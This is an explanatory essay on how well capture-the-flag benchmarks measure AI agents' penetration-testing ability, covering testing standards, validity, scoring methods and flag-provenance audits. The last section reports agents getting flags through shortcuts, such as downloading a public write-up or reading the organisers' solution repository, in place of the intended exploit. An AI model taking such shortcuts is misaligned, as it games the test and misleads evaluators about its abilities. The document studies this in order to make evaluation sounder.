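# Capture-the-flag benchmarks as measures of professional penetration testing

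## What a penetration test involves and what it means for a benchmark to measure it

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a client's computer systems, in which hired testers look for weaknesses and report them. Companies buy these tests hoping to fix weaknesses before criminals use them. Researchers now build AI agents, which are language models that run tools and take several steps without a person choosing each one, to attempt parts of the same work. They mostly score these agents on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are prepared security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. How well a CTF score indicates skill at penetration testing depends on what the job involves and on what evidence is needed to support a claim about a job from a test score.

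The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. According to the guide, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than a single one would. Scarfone and colleagues also warned that the work is labour-intensive and can put the client's systems out of action.

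A vulnerability scan is cheaper than a penetration test. A program compares the services running on a network with a database of known flaws and lists possible matches, many of them false. A penetration tester then tries to exploit the flaws to find out whether they are real. In practice, the distinction is less clear. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional testers for *Understanding Hackers' Work*, and the testers drew the line in different places and often began a penetration test with a scan. Broadly, a vulnerability assessment aims to cover many machines, while a penetration test aims to break one target thoroughly.

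A red-team exercise differs from both in having a specific objective, such as reaching a particular set of computers or a source code repository. The team always works covertly, partly to see whether the client's defenders notice, and may deceive employees as well as attack machines. It doesn't try to find every weakness, because it needs only one route to the objective.

These differences affect how much effort each job takes. Happe and Cito's interviewees put a vulnerability assessment at two to four days for one person, a penetration test at five to ten days (one to two working weeks) for one or two people, and a red-team exercise at thirty days or more for three or four. Tests that start inside the client's network take seven to ten days.

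### From contract to report

Practitioners wrote *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) for businesses that buy tests and firms that sell them. It divides an engagement into seven phases. Scarfone and colleagues use four, which correspond fairly well to those in PTES, and note that there are many acceptable ways to group the same actions.

| PTES phase | Starts from | Produces | NIST phase |
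|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement interactions | The client's request and answers to a questionnaire | A written scope, dates, permissions and rules of engagement | Planning |
| Intelligence gathering | The agreed targets, sometimes only a company name | A picture of the organisation, its systems and its staff | Discovery |
| Threat modelling | Client documents, interviews, the intelligence so far | A ranking of assets and of likely attackers | No direct counterpart |
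| Vulnerability analysis | The systems in scope | A checked list of probable weaknesses | Discovery |
| Exploitation | A list of high-value targets | Access to a system, or a record of failed attempts | Attack |
| Post-exploitation | A compromised machine | The machine's value to an attacker, routes onward, a log of changes | Attack, with a loop back to discovery |
| Reporting | Evidence from all the other phases | An executive summary and a technical report | Reporting, alongside the other three |

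PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* has the tester begin by asking why the client wants a test, which addresses it covers, at what hours the active work may happen, and how far to go after breaking into a machine. The tester must also confirm that the client owns the targets, because any cloud provider or web host involved must give its own permission. The tester and client then agree on the scope and the rules of engagement, which limit what testers may attack, how and when. According to the guidance for clients, a test should identify the risk to the business and "should not be an activity to see if the tester can 'hack' you".

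Intelligence gathering, or reconnaissance, varies widely in depth. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* divides it into levels, the most thorough of which is suited to imitating a state-sponsored attacker. At that level, testers cultivate relationships on social networks and study the target's business partners, probably over many hours.

In threat modelling, the tester works out what the client stands to lose and to whom. PTES's *Threat Modeling* requires every test to cover the business assets, the business processes, the communities of likely attackers and those attackers' capabilities. In its worked example, the technical design of a customer-management application reveals that the customer records, the obvious asset, share a server with the personnel database. An attacker could use the application to reach employee data, so attackers who had seemed irrelevant now matter. The model goes into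 the final report, where it lets the tester rate each weakness by what it means for this client instead of on a generic technical scale.

In vulnerability analysis, the tester looks for flaws and then checks whether they are real. Automated tools misidentify software. For example, a flaw in the Apache web server may exist on Windows but not on Linux, and a scanner may miss the difference. PTES's *Vulnerability Analysis* therefore calls for manual checks of scanner results. It also calls for the tester to check the scan's coverage and find out whether any machine in the inventory was down during the scan, and why.

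The tester breaks in only in the fifth phase. PTES's *Exploitation* limits this phase to gaining access to a system or resource by bypassing security restrictions, and describes it as a precise attack prepared in the earlier phases. Under PTES's *Post Exploitation*, the tester then assesses the compromised machine's value, based on how sensitive its data is and how useful the machine is for reaching others. Testers must also log every change they make, reverse it where they can, and destroy the data they gathered once the client has accepted the report.

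The report is what the client pays for. PTES's *Reporting* divides it into an executive summary, with an overall risk rating and a prioritised repair plan, and a technical section, with the attack path, the evidence for each weakness and the defences that held. A reported weakness, with its evidence and usually a severity rating, is called a finding. Testers also have to trace the causes of weaknesses. The standard states that "Root Cause is never a patch", meaning that a missing update is a symptom and the report should name the process that failed to install it.

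The NIST scheme has no separate phase for threat modelling, although Scarfone and colleagues do say that tests should reproduce both the most likely and the most damaging attack patterns. The two schemes also order the work differently. PTES numbers its phases one to seven, which suggests a fixed sequence, whereas Scarfone and colleagues draw a loop between attack and discovery, because each new foothold (the first access an attacker gains inside a network) reveals systems that were invisible from outside. In their scheme, testers also start reporting on the first day, with the plan, and continue through logs and interim reports to the client.

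### How testers spend their days

Happe and Cito's interviews give some evidence of how testers work in practice, which may differ from what standards prescribe. The evidence is limited because they interviewed only twelve people, all men and roughly from Central Europe, who described their own habits from memory. None of them mentioned PTES, and their checklists came mostly from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guides to application security. The seven phases are therefore better read as a list of what the job contains than as a sequence that testers follow.

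The study also does not divide testers' hours by phase, so it does not show what share of an engagement goes to exploitation. It does show where the effort goes within some kinds of test. Web application testers spend most time on authorisation, which they test by logging in as one user and trying to reach another user's data. This is slow because the tester has to know who should see what. A request that should fail may return data that could belong to either user, and no general rule determines which. By contrast, testers have good tools for attacks that insert commands through an input field, and these attacks have fewer targets than they used to. Several interviewees complained that the flaws behind them, common ten years earlier, now appear mainly in teaching, because modern web frameworks prevent them by default.

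Inside a client's network, testers start with methods that are hard to detect and move on to more noticeable ones. A tester may begin with only a network connection, look for exposed passwords, use them to reach more machines, and aim for the administrator account that controls the whole network. Two interviewees said that they often get that account in the initial phase. They then record the finding and try other attacks for the rest of the week or two that the client has paid for.

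Because time is short, clients and testers agree on shortcuts. Clients hand over login details, switch off firewalls that would slow the work, or let the tester start from a machine that they assume an attacker would eventually compromise. The interviewees overwhelmingly preferred this help to working without it, to save time and cover more of the system.

### The CTF task

CTF tasks come from competitions. An organiser builds a small system or file with a deliberate weakness and places a flag, which is a secret string, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The player receives a short description and some files or a network address, then submits a string, which a program compares with the flag.

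Most collections sort their tasks into five categories. In web tasks, the player exploits a flaw in a website to reach the flag. In binary exploitation, the player takes control of a compiled program, typically by corrupting its memory. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Cryptography tasks contain a weak or misused cipher, and in forensics tasks the player recovers information from sources such as a disk image or recorded network traffic.

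The CTF format appeals to benchmark developers because scoring is automatic, costs little, and leaves little room for argument. A benchmark can also give partial credit for intermediate subtasks. Professionals have some respect for the tasks too. Many of Happe and Cito's interviewees took part in CTFs and said that skills learned in competitions helped at work, and vice versa. One described encountering systems on the job that were already familiar from CTFs. But the interviewees also found the tasks narrow, each built around one vulnerability, and specialists in industrial control systems considered them introductory and shallow.

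The five categories differ in how well they match professional work. Most of the twelve interviewees worked in web security, but none listed cryptography or forensics as a primary or secondary field. Reverse engineering was common in tests of industrial equipment, which uses proprietary protocols, but Happe and Cito judged it unrepresentative of offensive testing in general. An average over all five categories therefore gives weight to skills that testers seldom use in an ordinary engagement, though twelve interviews are too few to establish the right weights.

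### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced the problem of what a test score means long before anyone used scores to evaluate software. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recounted in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the committee needed four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. They grouped predictive and concurrent validity together as criterion-oriented because both use the same procedure. The investigator gives people the test, independently measures the outcome of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. It applies to the harder case in which that ability cannot be observed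 directly and no single outcome can stand in for it.

A driving test shows how the kinds of validity differ. The construct is the ability to drive safely, but an examiner sees only a sample of driving. Content validity is how fully that sample covers the parts of the ability. Twenty minutes on quiet streets, with no motorway, darkness or rain, leaves gaps however strictly the examiner marks.

Suppose learner drivers who do well with the examiner also do well in a simulator and in their instructors' private rankings. This agreement between different tests of the same ability is called convergent validity. It is stronger evidence when the tests differ more, because two examiners who use the same route can miss the same weaknesses. Agreement between two CTF benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a CTF benchmark and a very different measure.

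Discriminant validity requires that a score not reflect some trait other than the one the test is meant to measure. If driving test candidates who grew up beside the test centre pass because they know its junctions, the test partly measures local knowledge. For agents, a similar problem is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data or search results.

Finally, criterion validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the real task. For a driving test, checking it means tracking drivers after the test and counting their crashes. This evidence is usually the most persuasive and the hardest to collect. For agents, it would mean comparing CTF scores with results in real engagements, and the closest researchers have come is a trial on a live network.

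Makers of AI benchmarks do this kind of checking unevenly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They selected the papers from 46,114 articles, filtering first by keyword and with a language model, then by hand. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the definition of the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring method and the makers' claims.

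Just over half the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Scoring relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer in 81.3%, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most when the claim is about a job.

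These percentages are less precise than they look, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers language-model benchmarks in general, not security ones. Still, CTF benchmarks are unusually clear examples of the typical features: artificial tasks, exact matching, and an ability made up of many parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of such an ability separately, and 61.2% of the benchmarks in the review set out to measure an ability of this kind. For penetration testing, the seven PTES phases are a reasonable first list of parts.

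### Two claims from one score

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. A benchmark can therefore be called valid only with respect to a specific claim. Passing a driving test, for example, is decent evidence that someone can drive a car through town but poor evidence that they can drive an ambulance.

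If an agent solves 80 of 100 CTF tasks, someone might conclude that it can often find and exploit a weakness in a vulnerable target, or that it can do a penetration tester's job. The first claim needs evidence about vulnerability analysis and exploitation, and CTF tasks test both on a small scale. The second needs evidence about all seven phases, and in most of them the CTF organiser has done the work before the agent starts. The organiser has chosen the target, given permission to attack it, and shown what is valuable by placing the flag there. The agent also knows that a weakness exists, which a tester facing a client's system does not. The task ends when the agent gets the flag, whereas a tester would record the finding and keep looking. In this respect a CTF task is more like a red team exercise, which has a set objective, than a penetration test, though it lacks the defenders.

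Arguably, a person who can break into a system will also manage the questionnaire and the report, because breaking in is the part of the job that takes rare skill. Happe and Cito's interviewees, who used CTFs to learn their trade, lend this some support. In people, the inference depends on abilities that CTFs don't test. A person who is good at CTFs can also read a contract, knows not to crash a hospital's server, and can tell a manager what went wrong. Whether an agent that is good at CTFs also has these abilities is a separate empirical question, and a count of recovered flags doesn't measure them.

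Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A firm that wants to send an agent to a client needs support for the claim that it can do the job, including evidence on scope, coverage and false alarms. Much less evidence can justify concern about criminal use, because a criminal doesn't need a client's permission or have to write a report.

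## How flags, subtasks and milestones become a score

The same agent can get a different percentage depending on what the benchmark's makers count as success, how many attempts they allow and how long each attempt may run.

Most CTF benchmarks reuse tasks from competitions, so their difficulty depends on who the competition was for. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level tasks and compares them with two other sets. InterCode-CTF draws on picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and its makers took 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks from CSAW, a university-level competition. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) counts only 19 web penetration-testing tasks among those 200. A score of 40% therefore means quite different things on the three sets. AI companies have widely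 adopted Cybench for testing their models, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025).

### From a run to a percentage

In Cybench, the agent works on an isolated Linux system with security tools installed. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its steps. The scoring program records 1 for a matching flag and 0 for anything else. The published score is the average over all 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and a score of 17.5% means the agent found seven flags.

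Benchmarks that require an exact match still differ in what they count as a success. Zhang and colleagues' program also records a success when the flag appears in a command's output, even if the agent never submits it. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to submit the flag as its final answer. In one of its cryptography tasks, the flag was the encryption key. The agent recovered the key but lost the last two characters because it overlooked some padding. The run counted as a failure, although a client would probably have considered the encryption broken.

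Limits on steps and reply length also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 15 steps per task and capped each reply at 2,000 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty reply under that cap, so they raised its cap to 32,768. Otherwise it would have lost points for reasons unrelated to security. Gioacchini and colleagues allowed 30 steps for simple tasks and 60 for realistic ones. One agent, working with human help, exceeded the limit on one of the 11 realistic tasks, which lowered its success rate on those tasks from 82% to 73%. In the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, time limits ranged from ten minutes to 48 hours, and only half the papers reported how long their runs could last.

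Money is another limit. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on CTFTiny, a set of 50 tasks they selected from NYU CTF Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76% at an average cost of $1.16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64% at $0.26. Someone could run Gemini four times for the price of one Claude run and might recover more flags, though Shao and colleagues didn't test this.

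### Success over several attempts

Many benchmarks give the agent several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. So an agent with a 25% chance of success on each attempt has a 76% chance of solving the task within five attempts.

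The opposite measure requires every attempt to succeed, which has probability p^k. For the same agent and five attempts, that is about 0.1%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the average success rate as a measure of capability and the share of tasks solved on every run as a measure of reliability. The two can differ substantially in security work. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on all three attempts for only 75% of the penetration-testing tasks. CheckMate, a system that combines a language model with a separate planning program, did so for all of them.

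The right measure depends on the claim. An attacker with plenty of time needs only one success, so pass@k is a fair guide to that threat. A client who pays for a single engagement cares more about the success rate of a single run, and may also want to avoid failed attempts because a failed exploit can crash the target. Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. In a CTF, each submission can be checked against the stored flag, but on a client's system the agent or a person has to verify the result.

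*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes pooling an agent's repeated runs on a target instead of averaging them, so that all the distinct weaknesses it finds are scored as a single campaign. An agent that finds different weaknesses each time may then be more useful than a steadier one that keeps finding the same weakness. Pooling only works when the score counts findings, because capturing the same flag again adds nothing.

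### Partial credit in three designs

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected in *PentestGPT* that earlier benchmarks gave credit only for a successful final exploit, not for the steps before it. They divided each target into subtasks and counted how many the model completed. Cybench and AutoPenBench also give partial credit, but they define and check the steps differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks and source | Who wrote the steps | What the steps cover | Who or what checks them |
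|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT's benchmark | 13 machines from two training platforms, HackTheBox and VulnHub | The researchers, from published solutions, revised after three certified testers solved the machines | 182 subtasks in 26 categories, such as network discovery and password cracking | The researchers, who carried out the model's instructions |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from four competitions held in 2022–2024 | The researchers | Questions about one puzzle, with no named phases | A program that compares answers |
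| AutoPenBench | 33 purpose-built targets, 22 for teaching and 11 with publicly known flaws | The researchers | Discovery, infiltration, detection, exploitation, flag capture, success | GPT-4o, with corrections by a person |

Deng and colleagues took their list of steps from the NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues and a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each subtask is either an action from the guide or the exploitation of one kind of weakness. The three certified testers worked independently, and the researchers adjusted the list afterwards because some machines had more than one valid solution. This makes the subtasks closer to professional practice than questions about a puzzle. However, every target in the benchmark is vulnerable, so a model loses no points for reporting weaknesses that don't exist.

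The models in that study could not run commands, so a person typed in what the model suggested and reported the result. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), a later benchmark with the same design, criticises Deng and colleagues for not defining how much the person could contribute, such as what to pass on after visiting a website. Part of the credit may therefore belong to the person. The later benchmark has rules to limit human involvement. It uses only VulnHub machines because retired HackTheBox ones are behind a paywall.

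In Cybench, the agent can work in two modes. In the unguided mode, it receives only the task. In the subtask mode, it answers a series of questions, and the last answer is always the flag. It gets up to five steps and one answer for each question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, which involves a website with one-time passwords, the agent must identify the file that exposes the login details, the file that contains the flaw, the faulty code, the kind of input that gets past it, and the flag. These questions cover the PTES phases of vulnerability analysis and exploitation.

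Zhang and colleagues calculate three scores from the two modes. Unguided performance is the share of flags recovered without the questions, and subtask-guided performance is the share recovered with them. Subtask performance is the fraction of questions answered correctly, averaged over tasks. In the website example, GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right, including the flag, so it scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 0.8 for subtask performance.

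The questions are also hints. An agent that has to say which file contains the flaw learns that one of the files does. Happe and Cito object that this guidance changes the performance that the researchers want to measure. The effect also varied by model. With the questions, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% of flags to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. o1-preview answered the most questions, 46.8%, but recovered only 10.0% of the flags with or without them. The top model therefore depends on the score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered the most flags without the questions and GPT-4o recovered the most with them.

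Cybench also has a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement. For each task, Zhang and colleagues recorded the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the unguided mode, no model in the original study solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, and models solved 73% of the tasks at or below that mark at least once. The scale was therefore a good guide to what was hard for those agents. However, first solve times also depend on how strong the competing teams were, and Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly between competitions.

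AutoPenBench has two lists of milestones for each task. Command milestones are individual actions, such as identifying the target machine, and stage milestones group these actions into broader phases. After a run, the benchmark uses GPT-4o to check the log for each command milestone, and a person can correct any mistakes. The progress rate is the number of command milestones reached divided by the total. The unassisted agent's progress rate averaged 39% on the tasks it failed.

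In 2024, a GPT-4o agent solved 7 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks alone and 21 when a person chose its subtasks one at a time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 a system called xOffense had reached 72.7% with a fine-tuned open model. CTFTiny leaves out tasks that its makers considered trivial or prohibitively hard, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 76% there doesn't carry over to all of NYU CTF Bench. An earlier system, D-CIPHER, scored 19% on the full set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer, stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what agents can do at the end of 2026, but they illustrate scoring problems that remain.

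### The arithmetic of partial credit

A partial score depends on how the benchmark's makers divide up the work. In an invented task, the agent has to find a server, identify its software, find a flaw, gain access and submit the flag. Run A passes the first four milestones but misses the flag, while Run B only finds the server. If each milestone counts equally, Run A scores 80% and Run B scores 20%. Splitting "find the server" into three easy steps, which both runs pass, would raise those scores to 86% and 43%. Splitting "submit the flag" into three steps instead, which both runs fail, would lower them to 57% and 14%.

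| | Flag score | Five milestones | Easy first step split into three | Last step split into three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Run B | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

Splitting the easy step more than doubles run B's partial score and narrows the gap between the runs from 0.60 to 0.43, even though neither agent did anything different and the flag scores stay at 0. In general, if a run passes m of M milestones, splitting one of the passed milestones into s parts raises the run's score from m/M to (m + s − 1)/(M + s − 1), unless it was already 1.

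AutoPenBench's milestone lists show the same effect. In its simplest task, the agent guesses a weak password, takes full control of a machine and reads the flag. An agent that gains full control and then stops scores 0.75 on command milestones (six of eight) but 0.67 on stage milestones (four of six). Across the benchmark, tasks have from 3 to 13 command milestones, so the same action can be worth a third of the score on one task and a thirteenth on another.

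Weights could fix some of this, but someone would have to justify them. There is no agreement on how much finding a server is worth compared with breaking into it, and choosing equal weights is also a judgement. A partial score is most useful when it is published with the milestones, so that readers can see where a run stopped.

### The case for flags, and against

Flag scoring takes little effort, is hard to dispute, and lets benchmark makers test the tasks themselves automatically. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task to confirm that it was solvable.

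Reading logs takes far more labor. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on the same set of challenges. More than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing over 1,500 logs by hand, while the computing cost only a little over $2,500.

In the same study, eight of the 13 systems produced a false flag on at least one challenge, sometimes by mistaking an encoded string for the real one. Replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't stop this. This is a good argument for exact matching, because a program that compares strings rejects a false flag immediately, whereas someone reading the agent's own account might believe it had succeeded. However, a correct flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it.

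The main objection to flags is that a score of zero doesn't show how far the agent got. An agent that completes every step of an exploit but fails to submit the flag scores the same as one that barely tries, as He and colleagues point out. The difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to improve an agent, or a client who wants to know where it needs help. All 19 papers in Happe and Cito's review, which date from 2023 to 2025, reported pass-or-fail success rates, and only 6 of the 18 systems they covered had results for intermediate steps. In the later survey by He and colleagues, 11 of 19 benchmarks still used pass-or-fail or pass@k as their main measure, and four used partial credit.

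Happe and Cito recommend tracking subtasks, but they criticise how researchers do it. A numbered list of milestones assumes that an attack follows one path, while real attacks branch, and several routes may lead to the same machine. On the website task, for example, GPT-4o missed the second step and still captured the flag. Also, if a milestone names a particular tool, an agent that gets the same result with a newer replacement may get no credit. Happe and Cito therefore advise defining a subtask by its outcome and listing what must come before it and what it makes possible.

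He and colleagues also acknowledge that finer scoring requires people to write and check the steps, and that it makes scores from different benchmarks harder to compare. These drawbacks probably explain why the overall completion rate remains the headline figure even in work that reports partial credit.

Shao and colleagues used a language model instead of fixed milestones to score agents' runs. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given an expert's written solution and a summary of each run. It scored the run on six qualities, including reconnaissance, exploitation and efficiency, which count equally towards an overall score. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, yet Pro had the higher overall score. Shao and colleagues conclude that Pro's reasoning was more structured.

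That may be true, but the score measures how closely an agent follows one human solution, so an agent that finds an unusual route could lose points. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest scores, also comes from the same company as the judge. Flash's eight extra flags seem to be better evidence of whether a system can be broken into.

In the same study, successful and failed runs received similar marks for reconnaissance and for understanding the vulnerability, but failed runs scored lower on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. If most agents manage the early steps, a list with many early milestones will give most of them a respectable score and do little to separate those that can break in from those that can't.

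### What one run can show

Agents don't behave the same way each time they attempt a task. Gioacchini and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the model's randomness to its minimum, then ran two tasks ten times each. The agent solved the simple task every time, though the number of steps varied. On the harder one, it exploited the flaw in 40% of runs. An evaluator who ran that task once would have recorded a score of 0 or 1 instead of a success rate near 40%.

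In their survey, He and colleagues describe a larger experiment by Erdem and colleagues (2026), in which each agent faced the same attack scenario 100 times. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. The survey reports five agents but a total of 400 runs, which would mean only four agents at 100 runs each.

The range reflects real differences between agents on this scenario, because with 100 runs each, chance accounts for an error of only about four percentage points in each rate. Single runs would have been much less reliable. If an evaluator had run the best and worst agents once each, the best would have come out ahead 64% of the time, tied 32% of the time and come out behind 4% of the time. For two closer agents, with true rates of 60% and 40%, the better one would come out ahead in only 36% of such comparisons, and the worse one in 16%.

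Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the original Cybench results, with one attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 17.5% to 12.5%, or seven flags to five. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models three attempts and kept the best, both scored 17.5%. This suggests that the two-flag lead from single attempts was weak evidence that Claude was better, though it doesn't prove that the models were equal, because best-of-three is a more generous measure.

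Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs for each model, and five is also the median in the papers they reviewed. Five runs are reasonable for a benchmark with dozens of tasks, but few for a single scenario. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 runs.

More runs also can't make up for having few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that measured success rates vary between tasks both because some tasks are harder for the agent and because each rate comes from a limited number of runs. More runs reduce only the error from limited runs. Even 100 runs of one scenario measure success on that scenario alone, so an evaluator has to add targets to learn how an agent does on others.

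## Whether a recovered flag shows that an exploit took place

More runs give a steadier estimate of how often an agent recovers the flag, but they don't show how the agent got it. If an agent can get the flag without exploiting the weakness, a correct submission doesn't show that the agent broke into anything.

### Ways to get a flag without the exploit

Sometimes a flag is left exposed, and an agent can find it just by reading the files available to it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs and found that agents had come across a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

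A model may also reproduce the flag or the method from its training data, since competitors publish write-ups of CTF tasks after a competition and developers train models on text from the web. Keeping new tasks private only partly prevents this. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a private task may still rest on published source material, which is common in cybersecurity, or follow a template that the model learned from older tasks.

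An agent with internet access can look up the solution during the run, even when the task is newer than the model. In one of CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the match. Whether this is possible depends on what the agent can reach in each run, so, as Angulo and colleagues argue, a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance for everyone who uses their tasks.

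Guessing seems to matter least. Agents in CAISI's logs often tried to assemble Cybench flags from words in the task description but never succeeded.

Some of these routes to a flag would be legitimate in a professional test. An exposed password on a client's machine is a valid finding, and testers routinely look up known flaws. But an agent that copies a flag from a write-up has done something it couldn't do on the job, because nobody has published a solution to the client's network. An agent can also earn a flag without visibly attacking anything. In a cryptography task, for example, a model may decode the message in its own reasoning, without running a program.

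### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTF-ABACUS, an auditing system for telling these cases apart. The researchers ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a HackTheBox set, for a total of 1,435 attempts. Every model worked inside D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner assigns tasks to executors. An attempt that cost more than $3 counted as a failure.

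The audit starts by merging the planner's and executors' logs into one sequence. Each step is a tool call and its output. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately label each step with a PTES phase and a technique. The techniques come from existing catalogues, such as OWASP's testing guide for web tasks. Using judges from two companies limits the risk that a judge favours models from its own family.

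The system then finds the flag's first appearance and first submission, which are both recorded in the log. Finding the exploit is harder because Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions to compare with. A judge has to infer which step first actually exploited the target, and that step must belong to vulnerability analysis or a later phase.

A run counts as a genuine solve if the target revealed the flag after an exploit, and as an "undemonstrated exploit" if the target revealed it with no exploit beforehand. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. Human reviewers checked all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. They judged that the agent had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from training. Of the other three, one had leaked from the run's own context, one was a guess and one remained unclear.

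Security researchers also re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that an exploit was undemonstrated. Those percentages are consistent with 72 of 77 cases and 13 of 15, so the check is fairly strong evidence for the first kind of verdict but weaker evidence for the second, which has few cases.

### What the audit found

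The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The paper's percentages and counts give the following breakdown.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in reasoning, confirmed by reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it where it lay exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

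Exposure was about nine times as common as recall and lookup combined. The share of recovered flags with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on CTFTiny. Cybench was also the hardest of the four benchmarks, with the median model recovering only 36% of its flags, so even a hard benchmark can give credit for flags recovered without a demonstrated exploit.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an executed attack, every model's score fell, by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they fit its other results only as percentage points. Of the 1,056 flags, 286 had no executed attack, which is 27% of the flags but about 20% of the attempts. Those 286 include 115 that reviewers accepted as worked out by reasoning. If these were credited, the average fall would be about 12 points.

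The models' order changed too. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the HackTheBox set. The overall falls differed by at most 5.2 points between models, so only models with similar scores can have changed places overall. The benchmark explained far more of the variation in how far a run's score fell than the model did. A reader might therefore discount a score according to the benchmark it comes from, and a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

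Benchmark makers also can't fix the problem just by deleting a few bad tasks. On 40.3% of the 196 challenges where agents recovered the flag at least once, some recoveries followed an executed attack and others didn't. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

Two runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail seem to be the result of broken tasks more than of cunning by the agents. In an InterCode task, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to run. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning. In a Cybench web task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target site, so it read the solution in the organisers' public repository. An ordinary benchmark would record both runs as successes, although neither agent interacted with its target.

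An agent that recovers a flag without evidence of an exploit may still have been capable of the exploit, and may have taken a shortcut because one was available. To settle this, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* comparing the score an agent gets through a shortcut with its score on the same task without one. The difference is the inflation. Milner and colleagues didn't rerun their tasks with the exposed flags hidden, so their count of flags that lack evidence of an exploit is an upper limit on how many the agents couldn't have recovered through the exploit.

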